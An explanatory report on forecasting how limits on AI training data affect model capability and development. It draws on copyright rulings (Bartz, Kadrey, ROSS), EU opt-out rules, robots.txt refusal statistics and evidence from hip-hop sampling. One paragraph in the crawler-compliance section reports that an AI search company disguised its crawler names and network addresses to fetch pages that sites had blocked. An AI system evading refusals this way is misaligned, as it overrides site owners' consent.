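# Forecasting the effects of training data restrictions from past changes in reuse rules

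## What is being restricted, and how can past rule changes help to forecast the effects?

Generative AI models, which produce text, images, music or code on request, learn from very large collections of existing work. Authors, publishers, photographers and musicians own the copyright in much of that work, and most of them never agreed to its use. Some have sued, and others have marked their sites as off limits to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Developers reply that a model that learns patterns from a book does not republish it.

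The dispute over AI training data concerns a reuse rule, meaning a law, court ruling or technical convention that decides when people may use an earlier work to make something new. Reuse rules are much older than AI. Courts and legislatures have tightened and loosened them for samples in pop songs, patented inventions and old books whose owners can't be traced, and economists and musicologists have measured some of what followed. Those measurements can help forecast the effects of limits on AI training.

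### How a training corpus comes together

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers train it by running text through it, comparing its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjusting the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. After trillions of these comparisons, the model can translate, summarise and answer questions. The text is called the training data, and the whole collection is the training corpus. More data generally improves predictions as long as computing power keeps pace, though the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) cites research from major developers suggesting that quality may matter more than quantity.

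Few developers publish full details of how they built a training corpus. One exception is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Filtering out spam, adult pages, documents of unusual length and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these by topic and estimated quality and drew on 3.15 billion for the final training mix, about one in eighty of the original documents. Common Crawl supplied 76% of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%. Some corpora are much larger. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens from web crawls, code, PDFs and synthetic data, which is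 text generated by software for training.

Nearly every step of building a dataset and training a model on it involves copying. Developers download works, move them between storage systems, convert their formats and save filtered versions. Before training they copy the corpus to faster storage, and during training the computers load it into memory batch by batch. The U.S. Copyright Office says the steps that build the dataset "clearly implicate the right of reproduction", the copyright owner's exclusive right to make copies, and that deleting the files afterwards does not change this. The finished weights may also count as a copy if the model can reproduce a work almost word for word. How often models memorise works to that degree is in dispute.

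### Copyright and its exceptions

Copyright arises automatically when someone creates an original work, and it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. It covers forum answers and holiday photographs as well as novels. Nobody knows precisely what share of training data is in copyright, but the alternatives to copyrighted data are small. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares 12.4 million public-domain images assembled by volunteers with the 5 billion images in a dataset drawn from the open web, a ratio of about 1 to 400.

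The law also lets people copy without permission in some circumstances. In the United States the main provision is fair use, which judges apply case by case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The European Union relies instead on text and data mining exceptions, which let people copy works to analyse them by computer. One covers scientific research. Another covers everyone, including commercial firms, but copyright owners can withdraw their works from it. Whether fair use or these exceptions extend to training generative AI is contested, and courts have only begun to rule on it. Many other countries have no such exception, so any use of protected material in training there effectively requires a licence.

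### Four kinds of rule

Nearly all the proposals for AI training come down to one of four regimes, or a mixture of them.

| Regime | What happens by default | Who has to act | Payment to rightsholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Developers may train on the work | Nobody | None |
| Opt-out | Developers may train on the work unless the rightsholder objects | The rightsholder | Usually none |
| Licence required | Developers may not train on the work without permission | The developer, who must find and ask the rightsholder | Whatever the two sides agree |
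| Statutory licence | Developers may train on the work if they pay | A public authority, which sets the rate | The set rate |

The column on who has to act matters because the default largely decides which works end up in the corpus. Finding, negotiating with and paying rightsholders is expensive, and these expenses make up the clearance cost. Objecting also takes effort, and Peukert points out that when millions of people each face even a small chore, most do not do it. An opt-out rule will therefore tend to leave most works in the corpus, and a licence requirement will tend to leave most of them out, even if the owners' wishes are the same under both.

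Statutory licences are the least familiar of the four, but they have a long history in music. The US Congress created one in 1909 because it feared a monopoly in player-piano rolls, and its successor is still in force. The US Copyright Office warns that an industry builds its habits around such licences and they become hard to undo, even after people have forgotten the original reason for them.

Real rules often mix regimes. The EU applies free use to scientific research and opt-out to everybody else. Under extended collective licensing, which some European countries use, a collecting society licenses every work of a given kind, including works by people who never joined it, unless the owner withdraws. American fair use is also hard to classify, because a judge decides after the event whether a developer needed a licence, and until then the developer has to guess.

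Some limits on training data don't require a change in the law. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should not visit, but compliance is voluntary. The Allen Institute's crawler, which gathered the academic PDFs for *Olmo 3*, follows these files and does not bypass paywalls. Other crawlers may ignore the files and bypass paywalls. If enough sites restrict crawling and enough developers comply, a corpus can shrink.

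### Three outcomes to forecast

The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments when it asked for views on AI and copyright. Developers and investors warned that compulsory licensing agreements would hold back the technology, entrench the companies that already own data or can afford to buy it, and push development to other countries. The venture capital firm a16z predicted "far less competition, far less innovation" and the loss of American leadership. These commenters had a great deal of money at stake, so their predictions are better treated as hypotheses than as evidence. But they did identify the right outcomes to forecast, which are how capable models are, who develops them, and where.

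Restrictions on training data can affect how capable the best models are, who can build models, or where they are built, without affecting all three. A licence requirement might barely reduce the capability of the richest developers' models and still shut out a university group. A strict rule in one country might lead laboratories to move abroad without making the world's best model any worse.

Rightsholders also suggest that unrestricted training could damage the supply of data. Peukert distinguishes existing works, whose number no payment can increase, from the flow of new ones. If photographers and writers produce less because they expect AI firms to use their work without paying, a rule that gives models the most data this year may give them less in ten years. Forecasters therefore need to specify a year when they predict capability.

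### Learning from a change in the rules

Nobody can randomly assign strict copyright law to some countries and loose law to others, which would be the ideal test. Developers can measure how much capability a model loses by training one model with the restricted data and another without it, but this cannot show whether companies would respond to a new rule by buying licences, moving abroad or giving up. There is also little economic research on AI and copyright so far. Brent Lutes, chief economist of the U.S. Copyright Office, said in 2025 that economists "have only just begun to explore" what AI means for the economics of copyright policy.

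Comparing countries with different rules also gives only weak evidence of the rules' effects. Peukert reports that research output, patents and new ventures grow about 0.5% faster where the law has a text and data mining exception or something similar. But countries that adopt such exceptions probably differ from the rest in many other ways, and the studies can adjust for only a few of them, such as population and prosperity.

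A natural experiment gets closer to the ideal. It is an event, such as a court ruling, that changes the rules for some works or people but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with a famous example. In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in the two states before and after the rise.

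The same logic applies to copyright. Suppose a court rules that documentary makers must license newsreel clips shot after 1950, while older newsreels stay free because their copyright has expired. The case and its numbers are fictitious.

| Clips reused per year | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsreels after 1950 (affected) | 400 | 300 | −100 |
| Older newsreels (unaffected) | 100 | 150 | +50 |

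A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 100 clips a year. But documentary makers were using more old footage in general, as the second row shows. If the later newsreels had also gained 50 without the ruling, they would have reached 450, so the ruling reduced their use by 150 clips a year (−100 − 50 = −150). Subtracting the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group is called difference-in-differences.

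It rests on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ruling. No one can observe what would have happened without the ruling, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before it. They must also choose whether to compare changes in absolute numbers or in ratios, and the same four figures can give very different answers. Reuse of older newsreels rose by 50 clips, an increase of half. If reuse of the later newsreels would also have risen by 50 clips, the ruling cut it by a third. If it would have risen by half, it would have reached 600 clips, and the ruling halved it. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental* (2025) points out that trends that are parallel in absolute numbers are usually not parallel in ratios.

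*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two more conditions, one of which is that people must not act on the change before it takes effect. If film makers see the ruling coming and hurry clips into their films in the last free year, the "before" figure is too high. Years of lawsuits have warned AI developers, so any future study of training rules will have to account for this.

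The other condition is that the rule must not affect the comparison group. Suppose 30 of the 50 extra uses of older newsreels came from film makers avoiding the new licence fee. Underlying growth was then only 20, so the rule reduced reuse of later clips by 120, not 150. It reduced reuse of all newsreels by only 90, because some film makers switched to older ones. Developers who lose access to one set of websites would presumably look for substitutes too, so a count of the documents they lose will tend to overstate the damage to their models.

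A fall in reuse can also take two forms. Suppose 100 documentaries used four clips each before the ruling. Afterwards, 75 might still use four while 25 use none, which is a change on the extensive margin (whether reuse happens at all). Or all 100 might use three each, which is a change on the intensive margin (how much reuse happens when it does). Both give 300 clips, but in the first case 25 films lose their newsreels entirely, and some of those might never get made. In AI, a company that drops its plans for a model is a change on the extensive margin, and a company that trains on a smaller corpus is a change on the intensive margin. The question of who develops models is mostly about the extensive margin.

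### Do results about songs and patents apply to models?

The main difficulty with this approach is that past rule changes differ from training data restrictions, and the differences could bias a forecast in either direction. A music producer who samples a record usually wants that particular record, whereas a developer rarely needs any particular web page and already discards most of them, so evidence from music could exaggerate the effect of restricting training data. However, the pages that restrictions remove may be unusually good. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that developers prize books, encyclopaedias and academic papers because they are edited and rich in facts, and publishers of such works have the motive and the staff to withhold them.

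Evidence from music sampling could understate the effect of training data restrictions because rights to web text are harder to clear. A sample typically involves a handful of rightsholders, while the *Olmo 3* training mix drew on more than three billion web documents. Peukert calls identifying individual rightsholders at that scale "close to impossible". A rule that only made songs more expensive could therefore amount to a ban on using much of the web.

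Rules on training data are also harder to enforce than rules on sampling, because a work in a training corpus usually leaves no recognisable trace in the model's output, while listeners can hear a sample. Past rules may have changed behaviour partly because the people who broke them were easy to catch. Age also matters more for data than for samples. A drum break from 1970 is still useful, but Peukert describes a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage in clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on the reader. Most text ages far more slowly than that, though a model trained without new writing would still become out of date.

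Each of these differences matters more in some cases than in others. The histories of sampling, patents, orphan works (works still in copyright whose owners cannot be found) and opened archives therefore each end with an assessment of whether the result plausibly holds for model training.

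## How far have limits on training data tightened so far?

At the start of 2023, very little stopped developers from training on whatever their crawlers could reach. No American court had ruled on generative AI training, and hardly any websites had told AI crawlers to stay away. Courts have since ruled and more websites now refuse AI crawlers, but neither change has closed off most of the web. Legal limits are strictest for pirated copies and for products that compete directly with their sources. Technical limits are strictest on news sites, and they work mostly because large developers choose to obey them.

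### American courts

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether training a language model on books is fair use. Both sided with the developer on that question, but their reasons conflict.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, and had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that its purpose (a model that writes new text) differed greatly from the purpose of the originals. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and he sent that claim to trial.

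In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was transformative but gave more weight to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original. A model trained on romance novels could help people flood the market with cheap ones, even if it never repeats a sentence from the originals. Chhabria thought this "market dilution" would often make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because the plaintiffs barely argued the point and offered no evidence of it, but the ruling binds only those thirteen people. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates more competing authors. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce far more than any pupil. The legality of unlicensed training in the United States depends heavily on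 which judge the higher courts follow.

Anthropic settled before the trial over its pirated library, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so in theory the company faced about $72 billion. The settlement covered past conduct and included no licence for future training. It discouraged developers from using pirate libraries, but a developer that buys and scans one copy of each book spends far less than $3,000 a title.

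The third case reached an appeals court. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that sold lawyers a search engine for court opinions, competing with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS trained the search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". To save effort, the writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters's editors write. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions.

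In 2023 the trial judge left fair use to a jury, but he later changed his mind and ruled that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes (Bibas, 2025). The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote for the panel, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel found that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, to become a direct competitor. ROSS argued that it had only trained on the headnotes and never showed them to users. In the passages that TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes, the court treated training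 as an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's program was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. Both San Francisco judges thought training transformative largely because of what a language model can write afterwards, so a court could accept everything in the ROSS ruling and still side with the maker of a chatbot. The ruling's reasoning about competition applies more easily to generative models. If a developer trains on a publisher's news reports and then sells a product that answers the same questions for the same readers, the publisher can now cite an appeals court to argue that training does not excuse the copying.

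Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS applies. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' lobby, states his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Mills reads the ruling most broadly, as a bar on unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The holding in the opinion's introduction is much narrower and rests on ROSS's similar purpose to Westlaw and its aim of replacing it.

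No appeals court has decided whether training a generative model is fair use, or whether market dilution counts against fair use. The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York, where most of the large cases are. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Litigation can be expensive, and ROSS blamed the cost of the lawsuit when it closed, years before the ruling.

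### The European opt-out

European law has a clearer default. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets commercial developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the rightsholder opts out. For online material, the opt-out should take an appropriate form, such as "machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify these opt-outs and comply with them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break such duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Rightsholders' power to refuse has therefore barely changed since 2019, but ignoring a refusal has become riskier for providers.

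The rule's weak point is that countries and courts differ on what counts as a refusal. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) compares five national versions. Germany recognises only machine-readable reservations for online works, Poland also asks for metadata, and Slovakia's text doesn't require any particular form. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a sentence in ordinary language might be machine-readable, but in December 2025 the appeal court called the question disputed. An Amsterdam court found that a robots.txt file naming only certain AI crawlers was not enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Hamburg case for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by October. By then the EU's Court of Justice had also not yet answered the more basic question in *Like Company v Google Ireland* of whether training a language model involves reproduction at all,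 and whether Article 4 applies to it.

The Commission has tried to settle the technical part by consulting on which opt-out protocols developers should recognise. The consultation ran from 1 December 2025 to January 2026, but by October the Commission had published no list. Even a list might not end the argument, because the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for model providers preserves the effect of opt-outs that rightsholders express by other appropriate means. A site's terms may also exclude mining, because the directive protects some of its exceptions from being overridden by contract, but not the one in Article 4.

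### How a website refuses a crawler

Most sites that refuse crawlers do so with a robots.txt file, which crawlers can ignore. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, trace the convention to 1994, when site owners wanted to manage badly behaved crawlers. The owner puts a plain text file at the root of the site. One line names a crawler, and the lines below it list the parts of the site that crawler should not fetch, often the whole site.

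Robots.txt became a tool against AI training in August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would respect it. Site owners can now name dozens of AI crawlers in the file, including Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Blocking CCBot has an outsized effect because many developers start from Common Crawl's archive, as *Olmo 3* did.

Site owners cannot use robots.txt to set a price for their pages. They can block crawlers only by name, so those who block Common Crawl to keep their text from commercial developers also shut out archives and academic researchers. Chowdhury (2026) notes in *terms.txt* that a site that blocks a multipurpose crawler to avoid training may also disappear from search results. Such crawlers made more than a third of the crawler requests that the network company Cloudflare classified in June 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards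 body, is drafting a vocabulary that lets sites refuse AI training, but the working group's charter rules out enforcement.

### How many sites refuse

For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training corpora. According to Chowdhury's summary, the share of tokens in those corpora covered by robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024. Among the most actively maintained domains, the share was more than a quarter. Lawenda reports that restrictive rules were more common among large sources, at 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains by token count compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

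Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot from the whole site in August and September 2025, while 9.5% blocked CCBot and 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot. Objections to AI don't explain all of this blocking, because some owners object to crawlers in general, and 4.0% of the sites blocked even Google's search crawler.

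The newest count is far lower. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled about 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains, looking for any signal that refuses AI training. Overall, 1.3% of sites had one, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. This doesn't mean that refusal has declined, because Lawenda counted mostly small, obscure sites, while the top million are popular ones. Within the five countries, sites on a list of popular domains opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

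Lawenda's figures are also too low because he took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which follows robots.txt and so rarely records a site that blocks it. To measure the gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the official Slovak registry. Of the sites that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the refusals. Any estimate of refusal based on the contents of a training corpus will be too low for the same reason.

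Websites' terms of service forbid much more than their robots.txt files do. The 2024 audit found that terms of service restricted 45% of one of its three corpora, and that they often contradicted the robots.txt file on the same site. For images, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion links to images with captions. The 50 largest image hosts supplied about 45% of the English-language samples studied, and 60% of those came from hosts whose terms prohibit scraping, so such bans covered about 27% of the samples. Crawlers don't check terms of service as they work, so these bans have little effect until somebody sues.

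### Who sets the signal

Many opt-outs record a software company's decision instead of the rightsholder's. Most site owners never write a robots.txt file, because their shop platform or hosting provider generates it for them. Lawenda compared the files with these companies' templates and found that default settings produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% of those in the other three countries.

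Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from one e-commerce platform, Shoptet. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' files that refuses AI training, and about 60% of its Czech shops now have it. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to the German level. Squarespace, a website builder, offers a similar setting but leaves it off by default, and 0.19% of its sites in the sample use it.

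The contrast supports the previous section's point about defaults, which make forecasting harder. The number of sites that refuse training use can grow by tens of thousands in a month because one firm changes a setting, even if neither the law nor what site owners want has changed. The number could fall just as quickly. European law has not settled whether a default counts as the rightsholder's own reservation of rights.

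Cloudflare could have a much larger effect than Shoptet, because more than 20% of the web runs through its network. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising on newly added sites, unless the owner objects. Cloudflare can block crawlers in its own network rather than rely on them to obey a request. Counts based on robots.txt don't include such blocks, so they understate refusal by an unknown amount.

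### Which sources refuse

How often sites refuse AI crawlers varies far more by type of source than by country. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared news sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable with sites it rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one. Archived copies show that the share of reputable sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% by May 2025. Reputable sites also tend to be more popular, but according to Lawenda, popularity alone does not explain the gap.

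Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern by a stricter test, the share of sites that block GPTBot specifically.

| Type of site | Share that block GPTBot entirely, August–September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| All of the top million | 10.6% |
| Top thousand | 25.2% |
| News outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| All rated news outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |

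Some of these refusals are bargaining positions. The *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* all allowed OpenAI's crawlers and blocked others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. When a news site refuses crawlers, its text is therefore often for sale, and the effect of the restriction depends on who can pay.

### Whether crawlers obey

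Large AI developers mostly follow robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Kim and colleagues also found some requests that ignored the rules, partly because other crawlers had borrowed the names of well-known ones. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared crawler names and changing network addresses to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in such findings, but sites are vulnerable to this tactic because even those that actively reject crawlers usually identify them by the names they give. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 16.9% of reputable news sites rejected requests carrying Anthropic's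 crawler names, but a scraper using another name would get through.

Restricted content can also end up in training data even when crawlers obey the rules. If a site blocks GPTBot but not the tool that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, its text can enter user conversations, and a developer that trains on those conversations also trains on that text. Similarly, CommonPool's builders collected image addresses without regard to the page on which each picture appeared, so people downloading a file from a separate host might never see a refusal on the photographer's own site.

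### How much a compliant developer loses

Robots.txt applies to future crawls and doesn't affect existing copies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a set of Common Crawl pages that software selected for educational value, and took only pages from the top million sites. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 barred Common Crawl's crawler from those same pages. A developer that kept the old crawl still has this text, but one that started collecting in 2025 would have to get it from older archives.

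So far the web has supplied replacements for restricted text, at least by one measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples from successive releases of FineWeb, the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu, and the share of text that passed the educational threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But the share of tokens from reliable news fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release, although part of that period came before AI blocking began. The experiments on restricted corpora address the separate question of how models' test scores are affected.

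These counts suggest that a developer that started collecting from scratch in late 2026 and obeyed every robots.txt file would lose perhaps a tenth of ordinary web text, a fifth of the best educational text and more than half of reputable news. These estimates combine measurements of different samples at different dates, and the one for ordinary text is the least certain. A developer that ignored robots.txt would lose much less but would face legal risk in Europe, where a valid opt-out is legally binding. In the United States, nobody has established that ignoring the file makes training unlawful. So far, American law has ruled out pirate libraries as a source and, within the Third Circuit, copying a competitor's editorial work to build a substitute for it.

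## What happened to hip-hop after courts required licences for samples?

In the late 1980s hip-hop producers were in roughly the same position as AI developers at the start of 2023. Cheap new samplers let them make songs from pieces of old ones, the law was unclear, and few of them asked permission. In December 1991 a judge in New York ruled against a rapper who had copied part of a pop song, and record labels began to insist on licences. Researchers have since counted the samples in songs from before and after the ruling, which provides a rare record of a creative field moving from nearly free use to required licences.

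### How producers built songs from records

A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a producer copies into a new one. *How to Get Away with Copyright Infringement* (Claflin, 2020) gives the usual length as anything from under a second to about 25 seconds. The producer can isolate one instrument, change its pitch or speed, and loop it. According to *A Call For Change in Copyright Law* (Willey, 2014), affordable samplers came on the market from 1984, and the machines of the time held up to 12 seconds of sound.

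Some producers used one sample per song, often the hook of an older hit, while others layered dozens. For *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola (2011) interviewed people who worked on the records with the most samples. The Bomb Squad, Public Enemy's production team, searched thousands of records for perhaps five good pieces and sometimes combined a dozen beats in the drum track alone. McLeod and DiCola guess that the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) contains between 100 and 300 samples.

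Hardly any of these producers paid in advance. The rapper KRS-One has said that his group cleared no samples on its 1987 debut. The duo EPMD paid when the original artists complained. Eric Clapton wanted $10,000 and the funk musician Roger Troutman wanted $5,000.

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. A songwriter or music publisher normally controls the one on the composition (the words and notes), and a record label often owns the one on the recording. A sampler may need a licence for each, and either owner can refuse. Singers can record a cover version of a whole song without the owner's consent, under a statutory licence that began with player-piano rolls. That licence doesn't extend to samples, and Claflin finds it odd that an artist can reuse an entire melody this way but not a fragment of one.

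Producers can spend less by hiring musicians to play the passage again, a practice called interpolation. This copies the composition but not the recording, so they need a licence only for the composition, which is usually the less expensive of the two.

### Three rulings

The 1991 case, *Grand Upright v. Warner*, concerned a song by the rapper Biz Markie that looped the piano opening of Gilbert O'Sullivan's ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)". Brandão Saúde (2020) recounts in the master's thesis *All Samples Cleared!* that Markie asked O'Sullivan's brother for permission in July 1991 and that Warner Bros. released the song in August without waiting for an answer. Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy opened his ruling of 17 December with "Thou shalt not steal" and referred the case for criminal prosecution. Markie had to pay $250,000, and Warner had to stop selling the song.

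The ruling cited no precedent, as ACC Docket's *Music Sampling* points out, and one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts. But earlier disputes over samples had ended in settlements, so labels had no other ruling to go by. Some set up departments to clear samples, and others wrote contracts that made the artist responsible.

The second ruling, *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films* (2005), was stricter and came from an appeals court, the Sixth Circuit. The rap group N.W.A. had copied two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, lowered the pitch and looped it. The trial judge thought no reasonable juror would recognise the source. The appeals court held that this didn't matter, because the owner of a recording has the exclusive right to sample it, however short the sample: "Get a license or do not sample." In a commentary on the opinion, Cronin calls this position "startlingly bold".

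The Sixth Circuit's judges did not expect the rule to stifle creativity. They reasoned that artists could re-record a riff in the studio, and that no owner could charge more for a sample than this would cost. They left open whether a sample might be fair use. Four related music companies had sued about 800 defendants over samples in rap records in a single complaint, which the trial court split into 476 cases, including this one.

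The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), also cited as *VMG Salsoul v. Madonna*. The case concerned a brief snippet in Madonna's "Vogue" that allegedly came from an older track, "Love Break". The judges held that a general audience would not recognise the source and that copying so trivial does not infringe. According to Claflin, a New York trial court in 2017 became the first to accept a fair use defence for a sample that was not part of a parody.

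Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* describes the split between the two appeals courts as still unresolved in 2026. The same two-second copy can therefore infringe in Nashville (Sixth Circuit) and be lawful in Los Angeles (Ninth Circuit). A label that sells records in both cities has good reason to clear every sample, so looser rules in one region may do little for producers.

### Fewer samples per song

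The most direct economic study is Jeremy Watson's *Copyright and the Production of Hip Hop Music* (2024). Watson collected data on which recordings hip-hop songs sampled, and used court decisions that strengthened copyright to estimate how the law affected reuse. Sampling fell significantly after the 1991 decision. Songs used fewer samples, but the chance that a new song contained any sample hardly changed.

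Watson also found that the fall was largest for the most prominent artists. This may be because rightsholders were more likely to notice a hit, and its maker was worth suing. New songs also drew on a narrower range of music. De La Soul's experience suggests how this could happen. McLeod and DiCola report that when the group began its 1996 album, its record company went through a list of artists the group should not sample. The list included George Clinton, who was in a legal dispute over his recordings; Serge Gainsbourg, whose family was fighting for control of his estate; and George Harrison, who disliked rap. However, WIPO's *Music Sampling in the Digital Age* finds that hip-hop and R&B artists still borrow across genres, while rock and pop artists mostly reuse sounds from within their own.

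*Hip-hop sampling aesthetics and the legacy of Grand Upright v. Warner* (McLeish, 2023) covers about 50 hip-hop songs a year from the Billboard pop, R&B and rap charts for 1988 to 1993. McLeish identified their samples by ear and with WhoSampled, a database that fans compile. The average number of samples per song peaked around 1989 or 1990 and fell to 2.5 in 1993, with the largest drop among the songs that used the most samples.

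| Year | Song with the most samples among those McLeish studied | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Public Enemy, "Night of the Living Baseheads" | 23 |
| 1990 | N.W.A., "100 Miles and Runnin'" | 17 |
| 1991 | Yo-Yo, "Stompin' to the 90s" | 14 |
| 1992 | Cypress Hill, "The Phuncky Feel One" | 11 |

No song in the corpus had more than 15 samples after the ruling. Songs with one or two samples were about as common as before. Songs with none made up about 10% of the corpus from 1989 to 1991 and a smaller share in the next two years. McLeish had expected the opposite from the literature on the case. As in Watson's study, producers kept sampling but used less.

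Producers also began to favour the samples that contributed most to a song, which makes sense if each one costs money. McLeish separates the loops that form the foundation of a song from the brief horn stabs, shouts and interruptions on top. Foundation loops grew from about 40% of all samples in 1988 to 59% in 1993, while the brief sounds fell to 7%. Long loops that copied a whole band at once became more common, and producers more often repeated one vocal phrase throughout a song, which takes only one clearance however often it plays.

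Interpolation, in which artists re-perform a passage instead of sampling the recording, partly replaced sampling. By 1993, 60% of the songs contained at least one interpolation. Snoop Doggy Dogg's "Who Am I? (What's My Name?)", released that year, has two samples and seven interpolations.

Before McLeish, the main musicological evidence came from Sewell's (2014) *How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample‐Based Hip‐Hop*, which followed five groups that released music before and after 1991: Public Enemy, A Tribe Called Quest, Salt-N-Pepa, De La Soul and the Beastie Boys. Their samples per song also fell, from a peak of 4.1 in 1989. According to Brandão Saúde's account of the study, the groups stopped combining instruments from several records in one loop and instead took each loop from a single record. They also began to sample their own earlier songs.

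McLeish objects that these groups, apart from Salt-N-Pepa, sampled more than most of their contemporaries, so they don't represent the genre. The pop-rap duo DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince used two samples in their 1988 hit "Parents Just Don't Understand" and one in a 1993 single, so they had few samples to cut. A study of famous sample-heavy groups will exaggerate the effect on hip-hop as a whole, but it is the right way to find the effect on the people who relied most on free reuse.

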